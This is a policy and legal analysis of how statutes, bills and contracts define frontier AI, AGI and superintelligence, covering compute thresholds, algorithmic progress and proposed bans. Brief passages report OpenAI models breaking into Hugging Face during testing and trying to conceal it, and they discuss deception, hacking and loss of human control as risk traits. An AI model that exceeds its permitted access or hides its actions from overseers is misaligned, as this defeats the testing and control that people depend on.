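These doctrines apply to federal agencies. State courts have their own rules on how far to defer to state agencies and how much a legislature can delegate, so courts in New York and California could treat the same definition of "frontier model" differently.

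No American court appears to have ruled on the meaning of "frontier model" by early December 2026. SB 53 has applied only since January, and New York's law does not take effect until 2027. A company that used far more than 10^26 operations to train its newest model has little to gain by disputing the definition. The first dispute may well come from a company near the threshold that has built on another developer's model, over whether that developer's compute counts toward the total.

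## How well training compute identifies the models of concern, and the alternatives

Laws that define advanced AI by training compute assume that the models trained with the most compute are most worth watching. That was a fair assumption when lawmakers adopted it in 2023 and 2024. Later evidence supports it less well, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

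### The arguments of 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for using compute to identify models of concern in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its main title with the later study for the European Commission. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more compute. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and criminals can use some capabilities, such as hacking. People also rely more on capable models, so failures do more damage.

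Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer that cuts a model's training compute to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker and presumably safer model. Nvidia, by contrast, could slow the connections on its A100 chip to get under the export limit and still have a product that Chinese customers wanted.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that as training compute grows, a model's abilities improve less smoothly than its errors decline. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. The article replies that exact answers are often what matters. It considers the jumps a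 reason to examine bigger models, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) drew the opposite conclusion from the same unpredictability. Hooker argued that if nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, governments cannot tell whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold, and that none had justified its choice. Hooker also argued that better data and training methods were making small models as good as much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) easily outperformed Falcon 180B (180 billion).

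That example is weak evidence because the laws count operations, not parameters, and a small model can take more compute to train than a large one if its developer uses more text. Hooker's complaint that the laws did not specify what to count is also weaker now, since the newer American texts and the EU guidelines deal with later fine-tuning. But the main claim, that the relationship between compute and performance was changing quickly, has held up well.

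### The largest models since 2025

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke that pattern. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than its immediate predecessor. It explains that OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text.

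A summary on Epoch AI's website describes the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessments did not find the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) estimates that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 took about 10^26, which is the American threshold. But Epoch AI had earlier estimated that GPT-4.5 took only 6.4 × 10^25, and if that is right, GPT-5 was well below the threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the definition in California's law would have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025.

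Training compute still separates the leading language models from the thousands of small ones quite well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train the leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Compute is much worse at ranking the leading models against each other, and in 2025 the American threshold was close to the compute used to train those models.

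### Counting the models above 10^25 and 10^26

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It rated only nine of the estimates as highly precise. Epoch AI calculated compute from a model's size and training data, or from the chips and running time, where developers disclosed them. For many other models, it inferred compute from the amount used to train models with similar benchmark scores.

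Epoch AI checked this second method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 2.0 × 10^25, so an official relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

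For the higher threshold, the best evidence is a forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. To project later numbers, it estimated the size of the largest future training run from spending on chips, the speed those chips offer per dollar, and how long training lasts. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. It gave three scenarios for the number of models above 10^26:

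| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls and few companies keep up | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, and counts a model and its fine-tuned versions once, both of which lower the totals. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models at 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. As 10^26 FLOP becomes an ordinary amount of compute, the forecast will probably miss a growing share of the models above it.

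The Center for Data Innovation objects that a compute threshold meant to cover a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. This is a problem for a regulator with a few dozen staff, but a smaller one than it seems from the number of models. If ten companies make 200 models, the regulator still deals with only ten companies, and much of the paperwork for one model can be reused for the next.

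### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers can match an older model with less compute by using better training methods and data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year, and their estimates differ widely.

Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two to six times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three estimates that all come to roughly three or four times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. It calls this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually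 be 60× per Year* gets 60 times by weighting some levels of performance more than others, and 16 times from the median.

Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and models outgrow benchmarks too quickly for anyone to track a long trend, so estimates based on a few data points can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that fivefold improvement in a month would give a 244 million-fold improvement in a year.

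The table shows how much compute a developer would need after three years to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Reduction per year | Where the rate comes from | Reduction over three years | Compute then needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Ho's range | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | Several studies | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 1,000 times | 10^23 |
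| 50 times | High end of Ho's range | 125,000 times | 8 × 10^20 |

Ho's best guess is that by late 2029, matching the capability of a model trained today at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^23 FLOP. That is the figure at which the European Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose. The rate of decline is uncertain, but even the slowest estimate puts the compute needed far below 10^26. Over the same three years, the compute used to train the leading models would grow 125-fold if the recent trend continued. A fixed threshold will therefore catch more models that are behind the best of their time and miss more that match today's best.

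The faster rates may be too high, at least for small developers. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods. They estimated the total gain from better methods at about 3,360-fold, compared with 22,000-fold over roughly a decade in an earlier study. Most of the gain came from two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of those changes grew with scale, so the total gain might be only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of training compute.

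If that is right, a small developer gains less from new methods than a large one does. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. They also did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the progress.

### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Distillation lets a developer copy much of what a large model can do without repeating the large training run. The developer has the large model produce many answers, or score many possible ones, and trains a small model to imitate them. This takes less compute because the small model learns from what the large model has already worked out. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

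A small distilled model can therefore fall well below a compute threshold that its teacher exceeded. A law can count the teacher's compute toward the distilled model's total, as the Commission's guidelines do. New York's law covered distilled models at first, but the Center for Data Innovation notes that the March 2026 amendments removed them. The teacher's compute is hard to count when a company trains on the answers of another company's model, because it may not know how much compute that model took.

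Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it spreads abilities more than it creates them. This partly supports the use of thresholds, because a dangerous ability may still appear first in a large model that the law covers. Regulators would then have some warning before smaller models acquire it, though at the rates in the table they might not have long.

Computation at the time of use also weakens the link between training compute and what a model can do. A user can have a model reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of independent attempts. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker with the budget for 50 attempts therefore has a much more dangerous tool than an attacker with the budget for one, even though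 the training compute is the same.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute of the main training run. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to that compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They acknowledged that work after the main run could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. OpenAI has since chosen to put more of its effort into that later stage, with GPT-5. Laws that count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning now look better designed, although they still miss the compute that users use when they run the finished model.

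### The filter defence

Heim and Koessler answer much of this criticism by arguing that a threshold need only pick out models for closer examination. They think Hooker overlooked this function. They would require developers to notify the government when a model crosses the threshold and to test it, and would use the test results to decide which safeguards the model needs. If a law requires some safeguards from the start as a precaution, they would let developers drop any that prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.

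Using the threshold as a first filter is a good answer to over-inclusion. A cheap medical screening test can likewise wrongly flag many healthy people, as long as a better test follows. But if the threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody has a duty to examine it, just as a sick patient missed by screening gets no further test. The filter defence was stronger in 2024, when Heim and Koessler could expect the compute needed for a given ability to fall gradually. It also assumes that the first test is cheap, which is less true where crossing the threshold brings annual audits.

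In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball similarly argued that a compute threshold was fine for getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government, but would probably be ineffective for rules that impose real costs on developers. The article adds that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, which could make it harder for chip owners and cloud companies to confirm the run's total compute.

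### How the alternatives compare

A filter has to work early, so it matters whether a developer can know before training that a model will be covered. The other practical questions are who does the measuring and how well the definition ages:

| Marker | Known before training? | Who measures it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Developer, with checks by chip suppliers | Badly, unless officials update it |
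| Effective compute | Only roughly | Developer | Well, if the efficiency estimate is right |
| Capability tests | No | Developer or outside testers | The standard lasts, but tests wear out |
| Estimated risk | No | Developer or regulator | Needs redoing as threats and defences change |
| Novelty to regulators | Partly | Regulator | Moves by itself, and drops familiar dangers |
| Number of users | No | Developer, after release | Fairly well |
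| Within a year of the best | No | Whoever ranks the models | Moves by itself, and drops older models |
| The developer's size | Yes | Accountants | Slowly, but misses cheap newcomers |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods are ten times as efficient as in a reference year, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. This would fix the ageing problem, but nobody knows the multiplier. By Ho's range, it could be anywhere from 8 to 125,000 after three years, so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree by a factor of thousands.

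Capability tests come closer to measuring what lawmakers care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal AI standards centre to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Developers can test a partly trained model, but the results still come too late to settle which precautions to take when training begins. A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has the same drawback. Ho also warns that companies can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. If passing a test brought legal duties, companies would instead have an incentive to make their models fail it.

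Estimated risk is an even better measure in principle, but it is harder to use. Heim and Koessler point out that risk depends on the model, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society can defend itself. A model that finds software flaws, for example, becomes less dangerous once companies have fixed the flaws it can find. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about how much risk remains, so risk is a poor way to decide whether a law applies, though it is a sensible way to decide what a covered developer must do.

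The 10^26 threshold was chosen partly because no released model had crossed it, so any model above it would be new to regulators. That reason largely no longer applies, with perhaps 30 models above the threshold by 2027. A law could instead cover any training run larger than those officials have already examined. Developers could check whether a run was covered before starting it, and the threshold would rise as officials examined larger runs. But this rule could drop models that officials understand thoroughly and know to be dangerous, which should stay covered. It would also miss small models made by unfamiliar methods.

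The number of users instead identifies the models whose ordinary mistakes would affect the most people, including models too weak to help anyone build a weapon. It doesn't help identify a model that a company keeps for its own staff, or one that a criminal could misuse with a single copy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so a model would qualify if it scored within about 14 points of the leader. This definition is broader than the EU's test of matching the most advanced models, and nobody has to update a number as models improve. But a developer can't be sure in advance whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what competitors release. And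 if companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders won't know how well the best models perform.

Hooker's proposal has a similar advantage and weakness. It would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. If the law covered the top 5% and developers released 100 models, it would cover five. If hobbyists then released 300 small models, it would cover 20, although the leading models would be as dangerous as before.

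### Regulating the developer

A law can also define the companies it covers instead of the models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A company's size is easy to establish, since the company knows its revenue and AI spending before it starts training, and accountants can check both. American laws already use such figures to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but only among companies that train a model above the compute threshold.

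The strongest argument for placing a duty on the company is that many of the risks are not specific to any one model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because harm can occur even if the company never releases the model. A duty on the company would apply throughout development, and would have avoided the question of whether the EU's rules covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during testing.

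A spending threshold has the same weakness as a training compute threshold. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes $100 million of compute today. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, the same ability will cost $100,000 in three years at today's prices. Epoch AI finds that AI chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, which lowers the cost to about $30,000. A spending threshold of $1 billion would still cover the companies likely to develop the ability first, but not the many others that could then afford to copy it. A capability test could cover those later models if somebody knew they existed and had a reason to test them.

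## Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence in contracts and bills

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, and "superintelligence" means AI that is well beyond them. Schuett thought definitions that compare machines with humans were too vague for law. Even so, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the term "AGI" for years, and two members of Congress want to make it a crime to build superintelligence.

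### AGI in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI came from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

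That definition works as a company's mission statement, but it is hard to apply. Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of job, and an AI system outperforms people at 60 of them, which together earn 30% of all wages. The system outperforms people at "most" work if we count jobs, but not if we count wages. The amount of valuable work also changes as AI improves. If software translates documents for almost nothing, translation may no longer be worth much, so it counts for less in the total.

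In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had later made an undisclosed agreement, in 2023, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is not a very good proxy for AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that can't do most jobs, while a company with a true AGI might earn much less if competitors had one too. Profits are easy to count, but the test depended on whether a system was *able* to generate them, so someone still had to forecast them.

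It also mattered who made that forecast. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, yet TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original clause as vague and one that OpenAI alone could trigger. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, so the panel could reject a claim but apparently couldn't start the process itself. The announcement did not give the definition the experts would use.

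The same deal also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before the panel verified it, the models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the companies set well above the largest systems of the day. The contract had a panel of experts to interpret it, but it still relied on training compute where the parties needed a limit they could check.

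In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process had not changed. Two months later they agreed to terms that made both unnecessary. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, the revenue payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the companies had revived it.

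| Date | Term | What it settled or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | The meaning |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | The measure |
| October 2025 | Expert panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | The judge |
| April 2026 | Payments through 2030 and licence through 2032 | Dates replace the definition |

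Both companies had expert lawyers, inside knowledge of the technology and billions of dollars at stake, and they still ended up choosing a date, which is far easier to apply. But a date defeats the clause's purpose, since Microsoft's rights no longer depend on how powerful the technology becomes.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A legislature that wants to ban superintelligence cannot replace the definition with a date. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has rules for three groups of systems:

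| Group | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Comparison with people, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| Systems with a "precursor" characteristic | A trait that could lead to superintelligence | Ban |
| Advanced AI | Training compute of 10^25 operations or more | Immediate pause, then a charter from a new federal department |

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face "the corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar use that phrase in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued with the announcement, and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

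### "Across a broad range of domains or tasks"

The first part of the definition in the sponsors' summary requires a superintelligent system to "match or exceed" what people can do mentally, in "a broad range of domains or tasks". It does not specify which humans to compare the system with. Suppose a model attempts 100 kinds of office task and does better than an average adult on 90, a typical professional on 45 and the leading expert on 10. The model meets this part of the definition if it is compared with the average adult, arguably meets it if compared with the professional, since 45 tasks could be a broad range, and probably does not if compared with the leading expert.

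The word "match" makes the definition much easier to meet, because an AI that only equals people is ordinarily called an AGI, and superintelligence starts above that. The "or" in "domains or tasks" may make it easier still, because a model could perform a wide range of tasks within a single domain such as law.

Press accounts describe a narrower test in the bill as introduced. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the system has to beat human performance in "most domains or tasks". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses "exceeds" rather than "matches". The model in the example would still qualify when compared with the average adult, but not with the professional, because 45 is less than half of 100.

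### Whether current models already qualify

The leading models of December 2026 match skilled people in several demanding fields. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that these models usually equal or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day.

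The same models are weaker at other kinds of thinking. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for a coin toss.

Under the wording in the sponsors' summary, a prosecutor would have a strong case that the best public models are already superintelligent, because the models need only match people, and programming, mathematics, physics and translation make up a fairly broad range. Under the wording that Stan describes, the answer depends on whom the models are compared with. They probably beat an average adult at most purely mental tasks that someone can set and mark on a screen, but it is much less clear that they beat professionals at most of their work. There is also no agreed list of human cognitive tasks from which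 to calculate "most".

The bill's structure suggests that its sponsors didn't intend the ban on superintelligence to cover today's models. They want a temporary pause for advanced AI, followed by charters for companies that meet the new rules. That would make little sense if the advanced models of 2026 were already permanently banned, so a court might read the definition narrowly. A defendant facing 20 years in prison could still challenge the text as too vague, as the defendants in the *Forbes* drug case did.

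### "Can easily be modified"

The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order had a similar provision, which makes sense because a developer could otherwise switch off a few abilities, sell the model as less than superintelligent and let customers switch those abilities back on.

The word "easily" is hard to apply. A modification that takes a leading laboratory an afternoon may be impossible for a hobbyist. As with an embryo's potential, it is unclear how much outside help counts. Removing a model's refusal to answer certain questions often takes little effort and adds no new ability, whereas months of further training may in effect produce a different model.

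A model's legal status could also change even if its developer never alters it. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027 that nobody knows how to improve cheaply, and in 2028 a researcher publishes a method that makes it far more capable for $1,000. The model is now easy to modify, so a company that still offers it may count as deploying a superintelligence.

### The capacity to disempower humanity

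The second part of the definition covers a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". In the summary, this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Stan and Cappelletti report that the introduced bill adds the destruction of humanity. A system can meet this part without being better than people at most things, since it may only need to be very good at hacking, persuasion or designing viruses.

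This definition is closer to the harm the sponsors want to prevent than any comparison with human test scores is. It also applies before the harm happens, because it depends on a capacity and not on an event. But that capacity would be hard to prove. As with embryo models, officials would have to rely on indirect evidence, in this case perhaps results from simulated attacks, and then judge whether the separate abilities add up to a capacity to disempower humanity.

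The summary presents undermining the government as one way of disempowering humanity, so "undermining" is better read as excluding a program that writes propaganda. Making voters distrust Congress would hardly disempower humanity. But the word could be read more broadly, and a bill with prison terms should state the limit explicitly.

### Precursor characteristics

The precursor rules would matter most in practice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include:

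- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

This approach resembles Schuett's advice to define the specific capabilities that cause a risk. Evaluators can look for these traits in a model today, whereas they can't test for the disempowerment of humanity. But some of the descriptions are very broad. Any chatbot that can bluff at poker can deceive a human, and software that edits its own settings has in a sense modified its functions. If the six traits are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" might also cover a better memory or a larger training run.

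Reason mainly objects that the bill would ban AI already in use. As evidence, it quotes the sponsors' press release, which says that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. People could argue over whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

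That objection is a strong criticism of the drafting, but it may not trouble the sponsors, who want to stop the companies that build these models. The objection to banning systems for what they could do, before they have done harm, is weaker, because a law against losing control of AI has little value if it applies only after control is lost.

The penalties also apply to reckless violations, according to Reason. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Because the definition is so vague, an engineer who honestly doubts whether a model is covered might look reckless for continuing to work on it.

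### The case for the ban and the case against it

Sanders argues that a system smarter than people could act outside human control. Roll Call reports that he considers it irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that his announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models tried to hide what they were doing. Casar rejects voluntary commitments because other industries do not get to set rules based on their own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill.

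The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake". Its president argues in *Sanders Casar AI ban would sacrifice American innovation competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he also hopes for medical breakthroughs. How much the country would lose depends heavily on the definition. A ban on only those systems able to overthrow governments would do little harm to medicine, but a ban on every model able to automate AI research might do a great deal. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach".

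The pause has the clearest definition of the three. It would apply from the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, which dozens of models have probably passed, so developers would know whether they had to stop. The vaguer definitions would matter more for models trained with less compute, and for all models once the pause ended.

The bill has little chance in the current Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

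### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, uses the idea of superintelligence more cautiously. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

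The term "superintelligence" does not affect who must comply with the bill. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization". A disagreement about the term would therefore affect what officials report to Congress, and a vague term does much less damage in such a report than in a criminal offence. The bill's purposes section, reproduced on Congress.wiki, describes the programme as a source of evidence for later regulation.

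The bill is stricter about changing its threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which both chambers have to pass and the president normally has to sign. The Secretary could propose a lower number or a different measure, neither of which the FRONTIER Act would let its Under Secretary adopt. If Congress did nothing, the 10^26 figure would stay. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force one review.

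### OpenAI's perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in late November 2026 that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

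They suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the cube root of their product, 1/64), so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

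Perplexity is easy to calculate and gives a single number, but that number depends on how a model divides up text. If one model uses two-character tokens and has a perplexity of 4, and another uses four-character tokens and has a perplexity of 16, both predict the text equally well, since two of the short tokens involve 4 × 4 = 16 options. Laboratories would have to correct for this and agree on test passages that no model had seen in training. Using human performance as a benchmark is also a problem, because language models have for years predicted the next word better than people do, including models that were far worse than people at most jobs.

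Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a developer near a limit could make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without weakening it at anything else.

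Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which seems the most serious objection. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way. Nvidia did something similar with the H20 chip's fast memory. Perplexity may still be useful as one measure among several, but a law that relied on it alone would probably do more to change how companies train models than to limit what the models can do.

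### "Human control" in statements by governments

Governments have mostly promised human control instead of defining superintelligence. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

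A human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. An officer who approved 600 targets an hour from an AI-generated list would be involved in every decision but have six seconds for each. Neither government has said whether that would be enough, or which decisions count as military.

American usage has also made "superintelligence" harder to use in an agreement. Roll Call reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Used that way, the term covers all AI, including spam filters, whereas Sanders's bill uses it for something that may not exist yet.

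The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports a warning that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The warning does not specify how much direction is enough. A researcher who sets a goal on Monday and reads the results on Friday has directed the work in some sense, even if AI agents made every decision in between. Britain plans to seek an international compact on human oversight during its G20 presidency in 2027, and its negotiators will have to decide how precisely to define what counts as human direction.

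A backbench bill in Britain would target "artificial superintelligence systems" by name. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, but that such bills very rarely become law.
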